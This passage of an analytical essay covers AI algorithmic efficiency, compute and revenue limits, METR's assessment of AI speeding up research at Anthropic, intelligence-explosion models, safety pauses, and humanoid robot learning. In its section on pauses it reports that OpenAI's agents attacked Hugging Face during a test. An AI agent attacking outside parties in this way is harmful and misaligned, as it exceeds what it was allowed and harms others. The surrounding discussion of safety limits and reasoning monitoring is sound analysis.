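If p is larger than q, the gain grows only while developers keep increasing the computation they use. At the computation typical of notable models in 2023, the extrapolated gain was 3,360-fold. Two scale-dependent changes, the move to transformers and the move to the Chinchilla balance between model size and amount of text, accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

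The measured rate of progress then depends on the old design used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more computation than the last but otherwise unchanged. The efficiency of these models seems to grow by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but stays at twofold when compared with an ordinary transformer.

This could greatly reduce the 40% figure. If only the other 12% of the gains had continued after computation stopped growing, efficiency would have improved by about 9% a year, and progress would have continued at about 4% of its earlier pace. That is close to a worst case, because it assumes that nobody finds another design as good as the transformer. Such a design could still bring a large one-time gain at the existing scale.

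*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training computation. If T is stuck at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, and raising A further has no effect. But the paper suggests developers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they were scaling up. If chips became scarce, they might look for other kinds of improvement.

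The evidence for scale dependence is suggestive but thin. Gundlach and colleagues' largest models had 29 million parameters, and their extrapolation to 2023 covers about five orders of magnitude. *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that changes in the scaling exponents made almost no difference, but such changes may be undetectable in its historical data because computation and algorithms improved together.

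Data is the main reason to expect something better than the worst case. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that even reinforcement learning succeeded partly because better data had made base models good enough to earn some rewards. Epoch AI's newsletter adds that models had recently improved without much growth in training computation, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

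Still, some improvements need large experiments before anyone can recognise them. Magic found that many changes that help tiny models do nothing for big ones, so it tests each change at three sizes, the largest using 100 times as much computation as the smallest. A shortage of chips could therefore slow the discovery of better algorithms as well as their use.

### The same level for less, further along the curve, or a higher ceiling

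Under the Chinchilla formula for pretraining loss, a threefold efficiency gain lets a developer reach the same loss with a third of the computation. A developer who uses as much computation as before can instead remove about 16% of the reducible loss, which is progress along the same curve. The irreducible loss, which is the curve's limit, stays the same in both cases. An efficiency gain raises the ceiling on ability only if it comes from a method that can do things the old one couldn't do with any amount of computation.

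There is very good evidence that developers can reach an existing level of performance with less computation. Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger model's outputs, is an extreme case. Epoch AI's newsletter cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT and needed 3% of the computation. But BERT had to be trained first, so the two models together took 103% of BERT's computation. Distillation lets followers catch up with little computation, but as the newsletter notes, it doesn't take a developer beyond the level its largest model has already reached.

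In DeepSeek's R1 paper, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's answers solved 72.6% of the problems on the AIME mathematics competition, while the same base model trained with reinforcement learning alone solved 47%. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond current limits might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

People often mistake cheaper training for greater ability. In 2024 Marcus criticised a popular blog post for claiming that the capabilities of language models were doubling every 5 to 14 months. The study behind the claim had found that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance was halving in that time. His objection was right, but efficiency does lead to greater ability if developers use the computation they save.

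Magic's ten times larger model is a simple example of moving further along a curve. OpenAI's steep fall in log-perplexity in 2026 is probably another, but outsiders can't tell how much of it came from efficiency, because OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* credits research and computing investment without separating their effects. Mowshowitz quotes a comment he attributes to METR that efficiency is a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

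At the estimated threefold a year, efficiency would have risen 47-fold over the three and a half years between GPT-4 and OpenAI's mathematics model. A rough test is to compare this with the rise in effective compute, assuming the Chinchilla exponent applies. If the floor of log-perplexity on OpenAI's code is 0.5, effective compute rose only 19-fold, so efficiency must have grown more slowly than threefold a year, even if OpenAI used no more chips. If the floor is 0.65, effective compute rose 270-fold, and efficiency could have tripled every year while OpenAI also used more chips.

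The evidence for a higher ceiling is weaker and comes mostly from new methods. GPT-5 scored 0.56 above GPT-4.5 on Ho and colleagues' scale, which is about a year's normal progress in six months, and it probably used less training computation. Most of the gain seems to have come from reasoning training, which also uses more computation for each answer. Changes to the setup also raised the ceiling in the small reinforcement learning experiments described earlier, but nobody has published a comparable measurement for a leading model. The evidence therefore supports the view that cheaper training and running make existing abilities cheaper to access and move models further along known curves, but that raising the ceiling usually seems to require a new method.

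### The price of a token and the price of a task

Prices per token have fallen a long way. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4 in March 2023 and $10 for GPT-5 in August 2025. But a reasoning model may write many times as many tokens per answer, so people disagree about whether AI has become cheaper to use. A buyer pays

cost per completed task = price per token × tokens per attempt / success rate

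If the price per token falls tenfold but the model writes 20 times as much, each attempt costs twice as much. If the success rate also doubles, from 40% to 80%, the cost per completed task stays the same.

In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues avoid part of this problem by measuring the cost of running a whole test at a given level of performance, which includes the cost of longer answers. They found that this cost fell by a factor of five to ten a year on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. They then looked only at open models, to reduce the effect of competition on prices, and adjusted for the falling cost of hardware. They attributed the remaining fall, about threefold a year, to better algorithms. Over the same period, the cost of running the newest models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year because they were bigger and reasoned for longer.

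Both sides of the dispute can therefore be right. A task that last year's best model could do has become much cheaper, while a task that only the newest model can do costs more than the hardest tasks did a year ago, so a buyer who always wants the newest model never benefits from the fall in price. If a new model costs ten times as much to run as its predecessor, and the price of its level of performance then falls sevenfold a year, that performance will reach the predecessor's original price after about 14 months. The ends of the two ranges give delays of 6 to 22 months.

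The study used tests rather than real work, so it leaves out the cost of checking answers and correcting mistakes. For many jobs, that cost will be higher than the cost of the tokens.

### Whether efficiency gains must level off

For any fixed level of ability, efficiency gains must eventually level off, and the fastest rates can't last long. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. Five years of 60-fold annual gains would reduce that to about 3 × 10^16, which is in the range Gundlach and colleagues used to train models with fewer than 30 million parameters. A model that small could not store most of the facts stored in GPT-4.

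Individual techniques have ceilings too. After DeepSeek's move to 8-bit numbers, developers can halve the length of a number only three more times before reaching a single bit. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, developers have already used up the gains from removing duplicated web text and rebalancing model size and data. Patel and Han warn that most of the data improvements they studied came from selecting better data from the same web archive, which can't continue indefinitely.

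Efficiency can keep improving overall, because stronger models set new levels of capability that researchers can then make cheaper to reach. But each further gain may take more work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that ideas get harder to find and estimates the returns to research at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. A return of r means that doubling all the research done so far multiplies efficiency by 2^r, so at the central estimate, efficiency slightly more than doubles.

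At that return, efficiency can triple every year only if cumulative research grows about 2.8-fold a year. The table shows what would happen if annual research effort and physical computation stopped growing at the same time.

| Years after both stop growing | Efficiency gain that year | Share of the earlier pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 times | 28% |
| 2 | 1.6 times | 16% |
| 3 | 1.4 times | 11% |
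| 5 | 1.2 times | 7% |

In this example, efficiency keeps improving without reaching a ceiling, but progress slows to well below 40% of its earlier pace within a year. At the top of the interval for returns, the gain in the third year would still be 1.7-fold. The 40% figure therefore applies to a case in which research effort keeps growing after the number of chips stops growing, even though much of that research consists of experiments run on chips.

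## What could keep the series going or end it

Efficiency gains shrink quickly if research effort stops growing, and research needs chips, electricity, data and money. Whether another S-curve follows this one therefore depends partly on how long companies can keep increasing these inputs. It may also depend on how much of the research AI can do and whether companies decide to slow down.

### How long the inputs can keep growing

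*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Epoch AI, 2024) estimates the largest training run that each physical constraint would allow by 2030. The table combines these results with other estimates of growth.

| Input | Recent growth | Nearest limit | When it might bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | The largest training runs need more than twice as much each year | Power for about 10,000 times GPT-4's computation by 2030 | Before 2030 |
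| Computation | Fivefold a year for the largest models | Chips for about 50,000 times GPT-4's computation by 2030 | About 2030 |
| Data | Roughly threefold a year | About 300 trillion tokens of usable public text | 2026 to 2032 |
| Money | Cost of the largest training runs up 2.4-fold a year | What revenue and investors will cover | Perhaps the early 2030s |
| Research effort | Leading companies publish no comparable figures | The supply of skilled researchers, unless AI can replace them | Unknown |

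Electricity is the tightest physical limit. If training computation kept growing fivefold a year from GPT-4's release in March 2023, the largest training run at the start of 2030 would use about 57,000 times as much as GPT-4. Growth would have to average a little under fourfold a year to stay within Epoch AI's electricity limit.

If growth in computation slowed from fivefold to fourfold a year, the change would hardly show on a chart of AI progress. With efficiency tripling every year, effective compute would grow 12-fold a year instead of 15-fold, which is 92% of the earlier pace on a logarithmic scale. If growth in computation later fell to twofold a year, the pace would be about two-thirds of what it was. A shortage of power would therefore slow progress before stopping it, and developers should see the shortage coming because power stations and grid connections take years to build.

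The date when money could become the limit is my own extrapolation. In 2024, Cottier and colleagues estimated that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. If the cost kept growing 2.4-fold a year from there, one such run would cost about $14 billion in 2030, $80 billion in 2032 and $460 billion in 2034. Few companies could pay $460 billion without far higher revenue.

Revenue has been growing faster than that. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. But the total could have accelerated even if no company's growth did. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic's share of it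 rises. If OpenAI grows 3.5-fold and Anthropic tenfold, the total grows 5.1-fold when Anthropic starts with a quarter of it and 6.8-fold when Anthropic starts with half. It is unclear how long Anthropic can keep growing tenfold a year.

Companies can also get a temporary boost by moving computation from one use to another. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January 2026 update, predicted that the boost from reinforcement learning would fade in 2026 or 2027, though METR's later results don't show this yet.

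Research effort is the hardest input to forecast. At the central estimate of returns to research, cumulative research has to grow about 2.8-fold a year for efficiency to keep tripling. Companies can't hire trained researchers at that rate for long, so continued efficiency gains would increasingly depend on AI doing the research.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI already speeds up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked with the company's data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Mowshowitz, who quotes the assessment at length, Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning, headcounts, training compute figures, and staff surveys. Brinsa (2026)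 points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version. METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, but readers can't check the central judgment.

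The speedup of 1.9 times mentioned earlier (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) comes from scores since October 2025 on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR also considered the redacted evidence and concluded overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. The team had disagreements, and Brinsa notes that the conclusion is the view of most of its members.

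The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The result also depends on which models METR includes. Anthropic had reported a speedup of 1.7 times when it released Haiku 5.5, and *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) attributes METR's higher figure to the addition of newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the speedup at Anthropic fell to 1.4 times when METR fitted the index to models from all developers.

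METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If Anthropic is moving 1.9 times as fast as before, 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so without AI's help it would be moving 1.18 times as fast. AI would then have raised the pace by about 61%. The same calculation gives 23% if the true speedup is 1.3 and 114% if it is 3.

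Anthropic's employees report much larger effects on their own work. In informal Slack polls, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence. The estimate could still be consistent with a twofold overall speedup, because if AI made about half of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole process would be nearly twice as fast.

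In an interview, one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup. METR also heard of early signs that AI might soon make important contributions without people, but so far it mostly assists them.

Anthropic's public account was more cautious than its private one. In an August risk report, it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. Brinsa also reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models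 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. The company told prospective investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

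Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speedup would give other companies a roadmap. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the most important claim about AI progress in 2026 dependent on the judgment of a few people.

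### Whether Anthropic was catching up

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist objects to METR's interpretation in a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread. Progress at the frontier roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, but nearly all of that acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's pace didn't change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. So each company has sped up once, rather than the whole frontier doubling in speed twice, and Anthropic may have got the benefit of large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI.

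If this is right, Anthropic is following the same curve as OpenAI but started later, and coding agents need not have caused its acceleration. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, because the agents weren't good enough then.

METR's finding about computation gives this objection some support. Suppose Anthropic's training computation grew fivefold a year throughout and its efficiency tripled each year before October 2025. If scores rise with the logarithm of effective compute, efficiency would then have to grow about 34-fold a year for scores to rise 1.9 times as fast. That is far above most estimates for leading developers but within MIRI's range of 16 to 60 for catching up. These inputs are industry-wide guesses because Anthropic redacted its own figures.

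Catching up doesn't fully explain the steeper trend. By autumn 2026 Anthropic was at the frontier and had fewer methods left to copy, but its newest unreleased models still fitted that trend. METR, unlike nostalgebraist, also saw internal evidence about the causes. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR says the lower figure of 1.4 could mean either that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The first explanation would favour a smaller acceleration.

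One large jump may instead account for much of the change. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, fits quite well. Two of the unreleased models on the chart share dates with public ones, so they may be versions of the same pretrained model and add less independent evidence than they seem to.

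*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, quotes Anthropic as saying that human research, without significant help from AI, produced the gains it could identify in that jump. According to the analysis, more training computation probably contributed too. This fits METR's view that AI's share was small at first and grew later, but it also means the 80% figure depends heavily on the models of summer and autumn 2026, which outsiders can't examine.

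I think the evidence favours a real acceleration at Anthropic in which AI played a substantial part. The 1.9 figure is probably a poor guide to the whole industry, because it compares Anthropic's fastest period with one when it was behind.

### When AI-assisted research speeds itself up

Even if AI has doubled the pace of research, the pace may not double again. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, discusses an equation from growth economics that separates the two forces involved. Divided by A, it becomes

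g = δ · L^λ / A^β

Here g is the proportional growth rate of A, the efficiency of AI. L is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, and is lower if researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. The exponent β measures how quickly new discoveries get harder to find as efficiency rises.

If λ and β are both 0.5 and AI quadruples research labour once, the growth rate doubles at first. But each gain in efficiency makes the next discovery harder, so growth returns to its original rate once efficiency has quadrupled. A single increase in research labour therefore speeds up growth only temporarily, though for a year or so this could look like the start of an explosion.

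The outcome can be different if better AI keeps adding to the labour. If AI does all the research, the amount of labour is the computation available for it, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the AI, so L = CA. Substituting this gives

g = δ · C^λ · A^(λ − β)

With constant computation, growth speeds up as efficiency rises if λ is greater than β. If the two are equal, growth stays exponential, and if λ is smaller, growth slows because discoveries get harder too quickly. The estimate of returns to research from the previous section, 1.07, implies a β of about 0.93. If researchers never duplicated each other's work, λ would be 1 and growth would barely speed up. But the interval for those returns puts β anywhere from 0.4 to 2.2, so we can't tell from the data whether λ is greater than β.

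Ord writes this more simply as

dA/dt = kA^m

where m = 1 + λ − β. (He calls the exponent r.) The table starts from an efficiency of 1 and sets k to 0.693 a year, which doubles efficiency annually when m is 1. The last column multiplies the growth for m = 1.5 by (1 − A/100), a limiting term that sets a ceiling of 100.

| Year | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 1.5 | m = 1.5, ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
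| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 4 | 10.6 | 9.3 |
| 2.5 | 3.5 | 5.7 | 56 | 29 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 8 | – | 85 |
| 4 | 5.7 | 16 | – | 100 |

When m is 1.5 and there is no ceiling, efficiency becomes infinite after 2.9 years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. Some limit slows growth first, producing an S-curve that rises more abruptly than a logistic one. In the last column, the inflection point comes at 60% of the ceiling, compared with half for a logistic curve, so there is less warning before growth slows. The last two columns agree closely for the first year, so estimating the ceiling of an explosion from early data would be as hard as it is for a logistic curve.

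Accelerating growth doesn't have to reach infinity at a fixed date. In Ord's example, dA/dt = A log A, efficiency grows faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date. The usual equation excludes this possibility because any faster-than-exponential growth it allows reaches infinity in finite time.

He also stresses the time it takes for one generation of AI to produce the next. Suppose the first generation takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. An infinite number of generations would fit into a year. But if training and testing take at least a month, the fourth generation arrives after 11.5 months, and at most 12 more can follow each year. Each generation may still bring a large improvement, but growth towards infinity is impossible unless the time between generations approaches zero.

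Training runs and experiments on chips set such a minimum, and shortages of electricity or chips could raise it. Ord's equations also treat A as efficiency, meaning the ability to do existing work with fewer resources. They don't cover how much more intelligent a system could become, which Ord calls an important gap.

According to the subtitle of Cotra's article, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. METR's chart can't yet show whether it does. Compounding progress should make scores curve upwards, but nostalgebraist describes Anthropic's scores as roughly straight before and after one bend. A single increase in research labour would at first produce that pattern. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several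 times during the assessment.

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki thinks the largest effect may come from AI working on pretraining algorithms. He argues that simple ideas in deep learning have gone unnoticed for years. After the sudden run of mathematical results at OpenAI, he considers a similar burst of pretraining discoveries conceivable as early as 2027. He admits the analogy is imperfect, because testing a pretraining idea takes experiments, while a program can check a formal proof immediately.

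### Pauses and agreed limits

Companies can also choose to slow progress, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release. It also held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models, and The Wall Street Journal reported that it had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns.

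Pauses this short are almost impossible to detect in the measurements. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a model delayed by two weeks falls about 8% below the trend, and METR's confidence intervals are far wider than that. A model delayed by three months would be 44% below the trend, which still isn't enough to stand out for one model, but several such delays in a row could look like a plateau.

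The choice of dates can hide or reveal such a delay. Most charts use the day a company releases a model, so they leave out unreleased models, however capable. For Anthropic, METR could instead use the day a model became available to most employees. A chart with those dates would still show progress at a company that kept improving its models but stopped releasing them, and would show none at a company that had stopped training.

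Statements about slowing down are a poor guide to what companies do. Dario Amodei called for a slower pace in September, while METR was finding that his company, Anthropic, had sped up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it. Each company has a reason to wait for the others to slow down first, so some researchers want shared limits that outsiders can verify.

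Under Pachocki's proposal for limits based partly on log-perplexity, developers would also agree on what they must achieve before going beyond the first limit, such as developing a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. Further limits would follow. He expects new and unpredictable abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, and wants developers to agree on how to test models at that level before anyone uses them.

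If developers kept to such an agreement, log-perplexity would fall in steps, staying flat at each limit and dropping after each safety milestone. On a chart this would look much like a series of methods that each level off, although the cause would be a rule. The rule would be the more likely cause if several companies stopped at about the same value while the computation needed to reach it kept falling. If pretraining had run out of improvements, companies with different methods would be less likely to stop at the same value, and efficiency gains should stop as well.

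Other measures could keep rising during such a pause. A developer at the limit could put its computation into reinforcement learning, and log-perplexity wouldn't reflect the gains from this reasoning training. A developer could also leave some code out of its training data, so that its model's score on a code dataset would understate the model's general ability. Identifying a limit would therefore take several measurements, as Pachocki says.

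## What humanoid robots can do and what limits their skills

Language models improved quickly partly because people had already written an enormous amount of text. There is no comparable record of how people use their hands, so robots that handle objects started with very little data. For walking and running, simulation can generate the data. This difference is probably a large part of why humanoid robots can now run a half-marathon faster than any person but still fail nearly half the time at simple housework in unfamiliar homes.

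### Learning to walk in simulation

Engineers often teach a robot to walk by reinforcement learning in a simulation of its body, motors and the ground. A neural network reads the simulated joint angles and balance sensors and adjusts the motors many times a second. The simulation rewards the robot for moving at the requested speed and penalises it for falling or wasting energy. At first the robot falls almost immediately, but training reinforces whatever actions kept it upright a little longer.

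In simulation, falls break nothing and many copies of a robot can practise at once. The American robot maker Figure reports in *Introducing Helix 02* that it trained its balance controller entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 parallel environments. If each environment ran at real-world speed, one hour of training would give the controller about 23 years of practice.

No simulation matches a real robot exactly. Engineers compensate with domain randomisation, giving each simulated copy of the robot a slightly different weight, floor friction, motor strength or delay. A controller that works across all these variations will probably work on the real robot too. Figure says its controller worked on real robots without further training.

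### The Beijing half-marathon

Beijing held half-marathons for humanoid robots in April 2025 and April 2026. The table compares the main results with the men's world record.

| Runner | Control | Time | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 winner | Operators guided most robots in the race | 2:40:42 | 7.9 km/h |
| 2026, first across the line | Remote control | 48:19 | 26.2 km/h |
| 2026 winner | Autonomous | 50:26 | 25.1 km/h |
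| Jacob Kiplimo, March 2026 | – | 57:20 | 22.1 km/h |

Only 6 of the 21 robots in Beijing's 2025 half-marathon finished, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record*. *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026) adds that operators had to guide most of the robots throughout the race. In 2026, more than 100 teams entered, and about 40% of the robots navigated on their own, according to Mint's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, posts time faster than human world record* (2026).

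The two fastest robots came from Honor, a Chinese phone maker. The remote-controlled one finished first, but CGTN (2026) reports that the organisers multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2. This raised its time to 57:59 and made the autonomous robot the winner.

The winning speed more than tripled in a year, though better learning was only part of the reason. Honor's engineer credited the robot's long legs and powerful liquid-cooling system, according to PBS's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half marathon defeating the human world record*. ECNS's *Honor robots claim top 3 spots at Beijing half-marathon* (2026) reports that the winning robot hit a barricade in the final sprint, fell, and finished only after staff had adjusted it.

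Sprinting has improved too. At a Beijing competition in August 2026, a robot called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, according to Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong' in 100-meter final* (2026). Usain Bolt's record is 9.58 seconds.

Race times can't keep improving at this rate for long. For another improvement of the same size, a robot would have to average 80 km/h and finish in under 16 minutes. When the times level off, the most likely reason will be the limits of legs, motors and batteries, so the plateau will be weak evidence about whether robots are still learning other skills.

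A robot's speed is also weak evidence of whether it is safe near people. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), the veteran roboticist Rodney Brooks advises staying at least three metres from a full-size walking robot, because its legs can swing violently when it falls. His current company builds wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids for investors' attention. Brooks calculates that doubling a robot's height requires at least eight times as much energy, since its mass rises with the cube of its height. The energy released in a fall depends on height as well as mass, so 16 times would be closer.

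### Why handling objects is harder to simulate

A walking robot mostly touches the ground with its feet, and it can correct a small error on the next step. A hand touches an object in several places at once, and the contacts change as the object moves. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, says simulation works well for walking and even backflips but is notoriously unreliable for handling objects. He explained in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (August 2025) that handling depends on tiny changes of shape and on friction from microscopic roughness.

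A simple case shows why. Suppose a gripper holds a glass between two fingers. Friction has to support the weight, so each finger must press with a force N of at least

N = mg / (2μ)

where m is the mass of the glass, g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the coefficient of friction. For a 300-gram glass, N is 2.9 newtons if μ is 0.5 and 3.7 newtons if μ is 0.4. A robot that learned in simulation to press with 3.2 newtons would drop the glass if the real surface were slightly more slippery than the simulated one. Pressing much harder would solve the problem for a glass but would crush a strawberry.

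Soft objects add another difficulty. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid block, but a crumpled towel can take countless shapes, and each pull changes many parts of it at once. Engineers can randomise friction and stiffness in simulation, as they do for walking, but the strategy that works best across a range of values wide enough to include every real towel may be clumsy with any particular one.

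### How a robot turns images into movement

Because of these problems, many developers train robots on recordings of real movements. The usual design is a vision-language-action model, or VLA, which extends a model that already understands images and text so that it also produces movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write its task as

π(Aₜ | oₜ), where oₜ = (Iₜ, ℓ, qₜ)

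At time t the model receives camera images Iₜ, an instruction ℓ such as "fold the towel", and the positions of the robot's own joints, qₜ. Its output, Aₜ, is a short sequence of future movements, which researchers call an action chunk. In a typical recent model, the process has four steps:

1. The model converts the images and the instruction into lists of numbers.
2. The part pretrained on images and text from the web combines them, which lets it connect the word "towel" with the right part of the picture.
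3. A second part, the action expert, uses this information and the joint positions to produce the action chunk.
4. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, takes new pictures and repeats the process.

A chunk might contain 50 commands for the next second, so the robot can move smoothly even if the model runs only a few times a second.

Developers get the training data mainly through teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely while computers record the images and joint positions. The model learns to reproduce the person's movements. It can't learn just the average movement, because one operator may pick up a cup by its handle and another by its rim, and the average would put the hand between the two.

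Many recent models avoid this with a method called flow matching. The training program takes a recorded chunk A and a chunk of random numbers ε, and mixes them:

x = τA + (1 − τ)ε

The fraction τ runs from 0 to 1. The action expert receives x, τ and the robot's observations, and learns to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise to the recorded movement. To generate a movement, it starts from fresh noise and takes several small steps in the predicted directions. Different random starts can produce movements to the handle or the rim, and few should end in between.

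When a robot learns by imitation, a small error can put it in a position that no operator demonstrated, where its next error is likely to be larger. Action chunks help because the model makes fewer separate decisions. Developers can also train the model on the robot's own attempts. Kadam and Parsa describe one such method, RECAP, which uses demonstrations, autonomous attempts and expert corrections, along with how much better or worse than expected each movement turned out. On the hardest tasks tested, which included folding laundry and making espresso, RECAP more than doubled the amount of work done and roughly halved the failure rate.

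### Success in unfamiliar places

A robot that has practised in one kitchen may fail in another. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) calls generalisation the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility and dexterity. The company's customers still face this problem. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service that lets developers upload their own data and adapt the company's newest models to each application.

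In September 2026, Figure ran one of the more demanding tests that a developer has reported. Its humanoid robots used the Helix 2.5 model to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 homes near San Francisco. Figure had trained the model for these chores in other places, with different toys, towels and bedding. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that Figure fixed the scoring rules in advance, gave no credit for partly finished tasks and counted any safety intervention as a failure.

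The robots completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, according to Леви's *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*. If the attempts were independent, the statistical uncertainty would be about five percentage points either way. It is probably larger, because attempts in the same home share furniture and lighting. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that these are company figures without independent peer review.

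Scoring rules greatly affect such results. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) reports that the model VLAct scored 82.5% on long tasks under unfamiliar conditions, while the same kind of model without VLAct's extra pretraining scored 47.5%. The test gave credit for each completed step and had only ten attempts per task. On a task with three independent steps, a robot that succeeded at each step 82.5% of the time would complete the whole task 56% of the time. At 47.5% per step, it would complete the task 11% of the time. By Figure's stricter standard, VLAct's result might look no better than Helix 2.5's, even though VLAct's tasks were simpler.

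Tests by outsiders have produced lower scores, though on other models and tasks. In *Embodied Interpretability* (2026), Physical Intelligence's π0.5 succeeded 24% of the time on tasks it hadn't trained on, probably in simulation. Among tasks it had trained on, it opened drawers 82% of the time but never fit a piece onto a square peg.

*VLA-REPLICA* (2026) tested seven models on real robots. ACT, a small model that predates the current generation, succeeded in 18% of trials in familiar conditions and 8% in unfamiliar ones. That is about 9 successes in 50 trials and 3 in 40, so the difference could be due to chance.

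*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) criticises the common practice of judging a robot on 25 or fewer attempts, usually without confidence intervals. If a robot succeeds 15 times out of 25, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 77%. The paper's own test, on a real robot arm, also measures speed by comparing the robot's output with that of a person doing the same task by teleoperation. Because the person has to use the same gripper, the comparison separates the model's weaknesses from the machine's.

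### What reliability does to long tasks

Housework consists of many steps, so small failure rates add up, as they do for AI agents. If each of n independent steps succeeds with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability

pⁿ

A robot that succeeds at 99% of steps completes only about 60% of 50-step tasks. To complete 99% of them, it could fail at only about one step in 5,000.

This formula can produce an S-curve even if the robot improves steadily. In the table, the failure rate for each step halves with each row.

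| Failures per step | 10-step tasks completed | 50-step tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 17% | 0.02% |
| 8% | 43% | 1.5% |
| 4% | 66% | 13% |
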